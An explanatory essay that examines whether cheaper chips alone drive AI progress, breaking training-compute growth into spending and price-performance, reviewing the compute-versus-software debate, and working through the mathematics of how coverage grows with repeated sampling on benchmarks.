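# Whether hardware alone sustains AI progress, and what more computing power does to the correctness of answers

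## What "hardware gains alone" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. AI models have become far more capable over the past decade and a half, and the amount of calculation used to build them, usually called *compute*, has grown too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since 2010. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

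People use "hardware gains" to mean cheaper and faster chips, bigger budgets for buying chips, or the extra answers generated on them. Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for the others. A popular explanation holds that hardware alone would keep AI progressing because chips get better every year, better chips let a system produce more candidate answers, and a correct answer turns up more often among more candidates.

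### Training a model and running it

A language model consists of a fixed calculation procedure and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of building the model, a developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The next stage, post-training, includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers set problems, a scoring procedure grades the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

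Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A standard rule of thumb for pre-training is six FLOP per parameter per token, so doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), roughly 1,600 times as much.

The parameters stay fixed when someone uses the finished model. The model takes the question as input and computes probabilities for the next token. Software then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Inference compute, the compute used to answer a question after training, therefore rises with the size of the model, the length of its answer and the number of answers. Because the draw is usually random, the same question asked twice can produce different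 answers. Each complete answer is one attempt. A user with more compute can request a hundred attempts, or use a reasoning model, which generates a long chain of working before it answers.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs or Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* ranks these chips as the most important physical input to both.

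A hundred attempts are of limited use to someone who cannot tell which is right. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is correct, such as a proof checker for formal mathematics, a test suite for a program, or a second model that reads the first one's essay. A proof checker is almost never wrong about the statement it receives, but a test suite can miss a bug, and a second model can make the same errors as the first.

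Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with a scoring rule. The scorer normally has an answer key or some equivalent, so a benchmark can record that at least one of a hundred attempts was correct even when a user without the key could not have picked it out. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt is called coverage.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques as software progress when they let a model reach the same capability with less computation. A developer can therefore build a better model with the same chips and budget. Any claim about hardware "alone" has to exclude this contribution, and its size is disputed.

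### Scaling laws

The best-known evidence that compute matters comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They describe a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the model's loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 1 gives 0.

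Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along smooth power laws in model size, amount of data and training compute. A common form of the law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives in its account of deep-learning theory, is

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is compute, *A* is a positive constant, and the exponent *α* sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. The constant *L*∞ is a floor on the loss. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) reports that this floor is usually interpreted as the entropy of natural text. People's writing is not fully predictable, so no predictor, however large, can reach zero loss.

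The exponent *α* tends to be small. If it were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would shrink the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent, and halving that part would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Under a scaling law of this sort, steady improvement requires compute to keep multiplying, because adding a fixed amount each time brings smaller and smaller gains.

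It is less clear how far the law can be trusted outside the range of the experiments. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude but treats the reason for it as an open question. One popular suggestion is that the model's power law reflects power laws already present in language, such as the way a few words account for most of any text. *From Approximation to Emergence* classes the formula as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes give different slopes. It also stresses that developers need to divide the budget well, because increasing only the model's size or only the amount of text leads to a bottleneck. The improvement attributed to "compute" therefore also depends on having enough data and using the compute sensibly.

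In the formula, *C* counts operations regardless of their price, so a FLOP on an old chip counts the same as a FLOP on a new one. The formula gives a model's loss on text. Lower loss generally goes along with better answers, but the formula doesn't measure the share of questions a model gets right.

### Three claims under one name

With these terms in hand the popular explanation comes apart into three claims.

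The chip claim is that AI keeps improving because a dollar spent on chips buys more calculation each year. Hardware gains in this strict sense are measured by chip price-performance. If these gains were enough by themselves, developers could freeze their budgets and methods and still improve their models at roughly the pace of recent years.

The broader total-compute claim is that capability depends on how much compute is used, whatever its source. A company that doubles its budget and buys twice as many of last year's chips has doubled its compute without any hardware gain. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* says, "The story of AI progress is dominated by scale", where scale includes data and electrical power as well as compute. Scaling laws are evidence for the total-compute claim, at least for loss, but not for the chip claim, because they apply regardless of where the operations came from.

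The attempts claim is that spending more inference compute on a finished model generates more attempts, so more questions end with a correct answer. This could be true even if chips never improved again, since a user could pay for more attempts, and it could fail even if chips were very cheap, because the model might keep repeating one mistake or nobody might recognise the right answer. The price of an attempt also doesn't closely follow the price of chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level chosen, while no chip has improved at anything like that rate.

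The popular explanation starts with the chip claim and ends with the attempts claim. It seems plausible largely because of the total-compute claim, which has the most familiar evidence. The chip claim is the easiest of the three to check, because one can ask directly how much of the growth in compute came from better chips.

### Where the growth in training compute came from

The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. *Trends in AI* also reports that training costs are rising 3.5× a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023.

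Compute equals dollars spent multiplied by compute per dollar, so their growth factors should multiply too. Multiplying the 3.5× growth in spending by the 1.49× growth in compute per dollar gives about 5.2×, close to the 5× growth that Epoch AI estimates for compute itself.

To divide the credit between factors that multiply, it helps to count doublings. If a quantity grows eightfold because one factor doubled and another quadrupled, the first factor supplied one doubling out of three, or a third of the growth. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings a year, and growth of 1.49× is 0.58 of a doubling. In logarithms, which do the same job,

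$$\frac{\ln 1.49}{\ln 5} \approx \frac{0.40}{1.61} \approx 0.25$$

Better price-performance in chips thus accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. If budgets stayed flat and price-performance kept improving at its recent pace, developers would need about four years to get the growth in compute they have been getting in one.

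The estimate of one quarter is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 1.36× to 1.66× for the chip figure, which by itself moves the share between 19 and 31 percent. The estimate also relies on purchase prices and manufacturers' peak speeds, and gains on real workloads can be larger or smaller. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×, which suggests larger gains, at least for inference.

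A more serious problem is that the periods differ. The compute trend starts in 2020, the chip trend starts in 2023, and Epoch AI gives no starting year for the cost trend, so the match between 5.2 and 5 may be partly luck. Epoch AI's quarterly table of chip sales makes it possible to check the result over a single period. The table's rows add up to about $3.8 billion of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, a 16-fold increase. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. The compute sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and price-performance accounted for about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. These figures cover sales to all buyers for all uses, so they don't directly measure training runs, but the proportion comes out the same.

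The table also shows that spending and performance per dollar grew at different times. During 2023, quarterly spending roughly quadrupled while performance per dollar hardly changed, so nearly all of that year's increase in compute came from buying more hardware. Performance per dollar rose later, and quickly, when Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most new spending.

Estimates of spending also differ. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, compared with the 3.5× above. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.49 gives only 3.6, which leaves part of the fivefold growth unexplained. Spending may have accelerated after 2020, or developers may have obtained more from each dollar in ways that chip prices don't reflect. Crediting hardware with all the growth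 that spending growth of 2.4× a year doesn't explain raises its share to about 46 percent, still less than half.

A developer can also double compute by running the same chips for twice as long. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth since 2018, the speed of each chip rose 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69×, and training time 1.53×. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, give the resulting shares as about 27 percent for better chips, 40 percent for more chips and 33 percent for longer training. The 27 percent measures speed per chip regardless of price, so it doesn't confirm the quarter, although the two figures are close. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, so buyers paid extra for part of the gain in speed.

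The 3.5× probably already includes the cost of longer training runs. Cost estimates like Epoch AI's spread the price of a computing cluster over its life and charge each model for the time it uses the cluster, so a run twice as long costs about twice as much. If the 3.5× covered only chip purchases, the growth in training time since 2020, about 1.4× a year, would also have to be multiplied in. The product would then be 7.3×, which is outside Epoch AI's interval for compute. However, Epoch AI does not explain how it derived the 3.5×.

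Training runs may also soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer could instead wait and start with better chips and methods. It expects frontier training to reach that limit around 2027. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but that again requires more money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes plans by the largest laboratories for infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

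Hardware alone does not explain why training compute has grown so fast, because companies also chose to spend more on it. It is plausible that they would never have spent so much had chips not become good enough to make the spending worthwhile, but the decision to spend is still part of the explanation. Whether capability follows total compute, and whether additional attempts yield additional correct answers, are open questions that a breakdown of budgets cannot settle.

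## Three views of what drives AI progress

While AI developers were multiplying their compute, they also hired researchers, cleaned up their data and changed their training methods, so their progress has more than one possible explanation. Some people attribute most of it to compute, and others to software, including better data. A third group doubts that the two contributions can be separated, because the most important software ideas help mainly when developers have a lot of compute.

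### Compute as the main driver

The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

Sutton's argument depends on how long a research project lasts. Over a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of compute, and the surest way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more than the length of a typical project, far more of it becomes available. A program full of hand-written knowledge gains little from the extra compute, and its complexity makes it harder to switch to general methods that would gain a lot. He thinks such programs eventually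 stop improving, and that the breakthroughs then come from two general methods, search and learning.

Search means working through possibilities by calculation. A chess program lists the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line and picks the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best play. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 30, though good programs skip most of them. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years trying to capture how people understand chess. The roboticist Hans Moravec also linked the rise of chess machines to the growing number of move sequences they could explore (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*,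 1998).

Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, and Sutton writes that this effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than in the 1997 chess program. A Go program learned a value function, which estimates how promising a position is, by playing against itself. Sutton also sees this pattern in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

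The attempts claim applies the search half of Sutton's argument to language models. The candidate answers correspond to the chess program's lines of play, and the verifier corresponds to its scoring of positions. Both approaches are appealing because nobody has to teach the system anything new, and the user only has to pay for more calculation.

The popular explanation is incomplete because many questions people ask a language model have no rules that determine the right answer. A chess program can score the positions it reaches, and the rules of chess determine who has won. In Go, the program had to learn how to score positions, so generating more possibilities was only part of what made it strong. Independent attempts are also a rather weak form of search, since no attempt uses what another found.

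In a May 2024 remark reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that in about 2011 progress seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. He said this changed with the paper on GPT-3, a kind of model that got better at a large variety of practical tasks simply by being made bigger. Better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", though he limited this claim to the time being, adding "Possibly not forever".

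In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, restated a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described as basically the same as Sutton's. He thinks clever new techniques matter little and only about seven things matter much: the amount of raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two things related to numerical stability. He says the pattern first seen in pre-training now holds for reinforcement learning as well, with scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising with the logarithm of training time.

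Only two of the seven items, raw compute and training time, are compute. People have to collect or design the others, so even one of the firmest believers in scale thinks compute works only when developers also supply good data and a suitable objective. CeSIA's *Scaling*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, follows the essayist Gwern Branwen in distinguishing two positions. The strong scaling hypothesis is that more compute and data with current architectures will be enough to reach transformative AI. The weak scaling hypothesis is that scale remains the main driver, but developers also need targeted improvements to get past bottlenecks.

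Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of his lesson. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he granted that they use computation on a massive scale, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also called the lesson an observation about one period of history that need not apply to the next 70 years. People who cite his essay to support ever larger language models therefore go further than he does.

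### Chips alone

Hardly anyone defends the strict claim that better chips alone would be enough to sustain AI progress. Sutton's examples are all of researchers who found a way to use cheap computation, and finding one is software work. He can sound as though he defends the strict claim because he names the falling cost of computation as the "ultimate reason" for his lesson.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) described AI performance as tending to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware. In an exchange published with the article, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware mattered (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If it was the typical researcher's computer, he argued, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Hanson's question is a problem for anyone who takes the correlation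 between hardware and progress as a full explanation, because that explanation leaves no role for the people using the machines.

Moravec didn't think fast machines were sufficient, either. He told Hanson's side of the discussion that most human intuition is unconscious and would require terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. But his timetable did depend heavily on chips. Grace (2015) reports that by 2009 he expected the gap with the human brain to take another 20 or 30 years to close. This was apparently because he thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990, though Grace knew of no evidence that they had.

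### Software and data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main complaint was that Sutton had counted only one kind of human effort. Deep learning's success at labelling images came from convolutional networks, whose designers built in the principle that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this principle would need far more computation.

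When designers leave something out, a system can make mistakes as a result. Brooks mentions an autonomous driving network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. More training images might fix the network, but people would have to collect and label them. Brooks regards that as building in human knowledge just as much as programming it would be, only at a different stage. People also have to choose the network's architecture and training method.

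Sutton has a partial answer. He had already named convolution and certain invariances as notions that modern vision networks keep, so he wasn't calling for networks with no design. CeSIA takes his warning to apply only to rules and features that encode what people know about one domain, and not to improvements that help a program use compute better on any task. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains no specific knowledge about language. If this reading is right, much of the dispute arises because Sutton asks which method wins as compute grows, while Brooks counts everything people have to do to make that method work. Judging whether hardware alone can sustain progress requires counting that human work, as Brooks does.

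Brooks also questioned whether computing power would keep growing. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. This was far too pessimistic for AI chips, whose speed has doubled roughly every two years since 2018. His warning that only very large companies with very large budgets could afford the training runs was more accurate, since spending has supplied most of the growth in training compute.

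The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of what forecasters often call "algorithmic progress", the part of AI progress that compute doesn't explain. His main example compares two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages with little filtering. Qwen3's developers trained it on huge amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it written by other models. This material closely matches what people want models to do and what benchmarks measure.

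He compares the effect to intensive schooling. A child who has prepared for an exam since birth will beat an equally gifted child raised in the jungle, even if neither has seen the exact questions. The child from the jungle may be much better at other things that nobody tests.

Millidge also points to laboratories' spending on training data. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from big AI laboratories. Doctors, scientists and other experts write questions and worked answers, and engineers build replicas of websites and computer systems for models to practise in. Millidge likens this to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose makers paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules. If he is right, the human knowledge that Sutton wanted to keep out of the program is now supplied through the training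 data, much as Brooks said it would be.

But the Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality. As Millidge says, Qwen3's datasets were also bigger, and more text means more training compute. He calls his essay "theoretically just vibes" and, as a proper test, proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article on Patel's website, describes a small-scale experiment of this kind in which data brought larger gains than model design. It also warns that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much.

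### Compute and software as partners

Anson Ho starts from a puzzle in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His rough guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But the two models' algorithms don't look very different, and Ho finds it hard to believe that a few design changes could account for a factor of a million.

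Better data could explain part of it. The rest may come from scale-dependent innovations, which save a larger multiple of compute in larger training runs. Researchers measure the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the innovation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a made-up example of a method that is worth a doubling of compute in a tiny training run and a thousandfold increase in a very large one. If developers adopt this method once and then keep buying chips to train larger models, its measured benefit will rise over time. An observer might mistake the growing benefit of this one discovery for a series of new discoveries.

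Small experiments in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the transformer's advantage over older designs widens with compute, and that such innovations account for most of the efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade. If so, the gains depended on compute and software together, because much of the added compute would have been wasted without the transformer, and the transformer would have been only a modest improvement with less compute.

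Compute can also decide whether an idea works at all. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successes, so a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. Ho suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, but the same idea became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Large experiments also matter because some ideas that look good in small models fail in big ones. Forethought adds that more compute may make good ideas easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer until now, even a clumsy version would outperform older designs so clearly at today's scale that somebody would surely notice.

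Making use of more computing power also depends on research into model design. As models grow, the numbers inside them can become extremely large or shrink almost to zero during training, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that much of the research on model design has been valuable chiefly because it removed such obstacles. Removing one may not reduce the compute needed to train a small model, but it can still make a much larger model possible.

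I would put less weight on this account for the most recent progress.

Ho himself notes that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Forethought also acknowledges that the evidence for scale-dependence in reinforcement learning is only suggestive.

### If compute or software stood still

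Growth in compute could plausibly stop. Fortune (2026) reports that even Amodei buys less compute than he could, because a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic.

Sutton's essay suggests that if computing power stopped growing, progress would slow and eventually level off. He writes that with constant computation, drawing on human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance, and he believes that this approach eventually plateaus. If software stood still while computing power kept growing, believers in the strong scaling hypothesis would expect models of the present kind to keep improving as they got bigger. Amodei's list supports this only if the supply of good, varied data grows as well.

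Millidge's argument implies that progress could continue with a fixed amount of compute as long as developers kept finding better data. He points to substantial improvements among models of the same size and training compute, such as Microsoft's small Phi models. Compute without better data would achieve much less. He thinks a model with GPT-4's compute and GPT-3's kind of data would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even if there were enough of that data to train it on. Nobody is known to have trained such a model, and it might still have been much better than GPT-3.

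Progress through data could also slow, because developers can only filter a fixed stock of text so many times. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* raises the possibility that pre-training will stall if text written by models proves a poor substitute for new human text, but gives no reason to expect this.

If compute and software depend on each other, a freeze in compute would slow software down too. Extrapolating from the MIT experiments, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed at a small scale, compared with about every seven months as compute grew. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute would have come from the switch to transformers, so progress would be far slower without another discovery of that size. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since researchers would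 otherwise have found them already, though he allows that better data and practice environments might provide them. Forethought also cautions that more ideas may be available at today's scale than in the past.

If nobody invented new software methods but compute kept growing, measured software efficiency would still rise against an old baseline, because some known methods yield larger savings at larger scale. This could last until models became too large for existing methods to train reliably.

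### Five questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to five questions on which evidence can bear.

1. **Do more attempts keep finding correct answers?** If search works for language models as it worked for chess, coverage should keep rising as attempts multiply. If some problems lie beyond what a model can produce, only a better model will help with those.

2. **Can anyone recognise the correct answers?** Search pays off in chess because the program can score what it finds. Language models need a verifier that does the same job.

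3. **Do reasoning models beat repeated guessing?** They might simply be a more convenient way to spend inference compute. If they solve more problems than an ordinary model does with the same compute spread over many attempts, then the training that taught them to reason has added something, and that training is software as well as compute.

4. **What does past progress owe to compute, algorithms and data?** Sutton's followers expect compute to dominate and Millidge expects data to account for most of the remainder. If the major innovations are scale-dependent, the shares will change with the amount of compute at which one measures them.

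5. **What happens when training compute grows slowly?** A marked slowdown in capability would favour those who see compute as the main driver, or as software's necessary partner. Continued rapid progress would favour Brooks and Millidge, provided that developers had not merely moved their spending from training to inference.

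## How more attempts produce more correct answers

If each attempt has the same nonzero chance of being correct, the probability that they all fail shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With enough attempts, at least one correct answer becomes almost certain, however unlikely it was on the first try.

In practice, making more attempts works only if the chance of success is high enough that somebody can afford as many as it takes. Coverage doesn't measure whether anyone can pick out the correct answer.

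### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt at a particular problem is correct. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Otherwise at least one of them succeeds, so

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so 100 attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one correct answer. Ten attempts give just under 10 percent, and 300 give about 95 percent. For any small probability of success *p*, 1/*p* attempts give about a 63 percent chance and 3/*p* give about 95 percent. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts on average therefore needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent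 chance of success.

The independence assumption is fairly safe because software draws each answer afresh, so one attempt has no influence on the next. Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using logs from a small Llama model that had tried each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. A model that keeps making the same mistake on a problem still fits the formula, because it has a low *p* on that problem.

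### Experiments with thousands of attempts

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs for each problem from a programming contest. AlphaCode ran every program on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99 percent of them. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted at most ten. When the best version generated a million programs per problem instead of 1,000, the share of problems it solved in a validation set rose from 21.0 to 34.2 percent. The solve rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, and Li and colleagues warned that the costs "quickly become prohibitive".

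AlphaCode's score depended partly on how well it chose its ten submissions. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage itself, and on a wider range of tasks. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, make 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets:

- 128 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems;
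- 128 from MATH, which is harder;
- 130 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language whose proof checker verifies every step;
- programming problems from CodeContests, the dataset that DeepMind had assembled for AlphaCode.

On MATH, the smaller Llama's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.44 percent with 10,000, or all but two of the 128 problems. This hundredfold increase in attempts cut the share of unsolved problems by a factor of 11.

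The fifth task was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software. Each attempt is a long exchange in which the model explores and edits the code, so Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts per fault. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, as judged by each project's own tests. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 percent. Extra attempts could also be good value. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the faults for about $11 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same surrounding software, fixed 26.7 percent for $51.

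Whether a small model with many attempts does better than a larger one with fewer depends on the task. When Brown and colleagues compared the two Llama models at equal inference compute, the smaller one had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems, but the larger one almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

Some of the biggest proportional gains came from very weak models. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, rose from 0.27 percent on MATH with one attempt to 57 percent with 10,000. I would read that figure cautiously, because only the final answer was scored, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama's correct GSM8K answers and found valid reasoning in more than 90 percent of them, but Llama is a much stronger model than Pythia.

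Guessing can strongly affect results when a model gets many attempts. Answers to the American contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 2,048 times per problem would hit the correct answer at least once on about 87 percent of the problems. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the same number of attempts on AIME problems to test what a model can solve. Language models don't guess uniformly, so the 87 percent figure doesn't discredit such measurements, but it is a reason to prefer benchmarks whose answers are hard to guess.

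Brown and colleagues also looked for a general law. For coverage *c* after *k* attempts, they fitted

$$\log c \approx a\,k^{b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models and tasks. Where coverage rises towards 100 percent, both are negative, so as attempts multiply, *k*ᵇ shrinks, log *c* approaches zero, and *c* approaches 1. The paper calls this an exponentiated power law, because solving for *c* means taking the exponential of a power of *k*. The formula fitted most of the curves well, though not those for the Lean problems. However, whenever *b* is negative, the formula implies that coverage approaches 100 percent, whatever the data. A good fit up to 10,000 attempts is therefore weak evidence that every problem would eventually be solved.

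### Why coverage rises slowly over a whole benchmark

For any single problem, the probability that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, because each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Coverage, the share of a benchmark's problems solved by at least one attempt, approaches its limit much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the difference to some problems being far harder than others.

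Suppose that on each attempt, a model has a 50 percent chance of solving any problem in one half of a benchmark and a 0.1 percent chance of solving any problem in the other half, for an average of about 25 percent. Using that average in the formula gives 94 percent coverage after ten attempts, but the true coverage is only about 50 percent.

| Attempts | Easy half (*p* = 0.5) | Hard half (*p* = 0.001) | Whole benchmark | If every problem had the average *p* |
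|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 94% |
| 100 | about 100% | 10% | 55% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 63% | 82% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

The first ten attempts solve nearly all of the easy half of the problems. Further gains in coverage then depend on the harder problems, which need about a thousand attempts each.

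The same thing happened on MATH. According to Bay and Yearick's reanalysis of the published logs, the smaller Llama's single attempts were correct 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem had offered that chance, ten attempts would have covered about 96 percent of them and 100 attempts practically all. But 100 attempts left 17 percent unsolved. Bay and Yearick prove that calculating coverage from the average always overstates it when problems differ in difficulty and the model makes more than one attempt.

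Real benchmarks contain problems of many levels of difficulty. If a benchmark has equal numbers of problems with about a one in ten, one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on chance of being solved on a single attempt, each tenfold increase in attempts makes one more level solvable and adds about the same number of solved problems. Coverage plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts is then roughly a straight line, much like the curves for AlphaCode and Llama.

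Schaeffer and colleagues worked out when the share of unsolved problems follows a power law. For large *k*, it falls in proportion to *k*⁻ʳ if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ʳ⁻¹, and under mild conditions the converse holds too. The simplest case is *r* = 1, where problems are spread evenly over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. Averaging the failure probability over them gives

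$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

so 9 attempts leave a tenth of the problems unsolved and 99 leave a hundredth. A smaller *r* means that more problems crowd towards zero, and progress gets much more expensive. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/*r*) times as many attempts, which is a doubling when *r* = 1, a quadrupling when *r* = 0.5, and about a thousandfold increase when *r* = 0.1.

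Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the pattern using Pythia models' attempts at the 128 MATH problems. The curve for each problem was exponential, while the average across problems followed a power law. The benefit of additional attempts therefore depends on how many of a benchmark's problems are very hard for a given model. A result on one benchmark may be of little use for predicting results on another.

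### Problems that more attempts do not reach

If *p* is zero for a problem, the formula gives zero coverage for any number of attempts. Bay and Yearick show that, as attempts increase, coverage over a benchmark approaches but can't exceed 100 percent minus the percentage of such problems.

*p* is seldom exactly zero, because a language model normally gives every possible token, and therefore every possible answer, at least a tiny probability. Brown and colleagues note that such a model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. Their paper's title alludes to the theorem that a monkey hitting keys at random forever will eventually type any given text. But a positive probability can be too small to be useful in practice. A monkey with 27 keys would need about 4 × 10²⁸ attempts, on average, to type one particular 20-character phrase.

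In some cases, the chance of success is truly zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, attempts at FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, have a hard limit of one million tokens, so a model that needs more to finish will always fail. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark that asks AI systems to prove or disprove open conjectures in Lean. It mentions the more unusual possibility that a conjecture could, in principle, be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither a proof nor a disproof exists.

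More commonly, the model lacks some ability that the problem requires. All eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested failed every CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, though the same family did well on MATH. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If so, extra chips for running the finished models would have helped little, and training on more code would have helped more.

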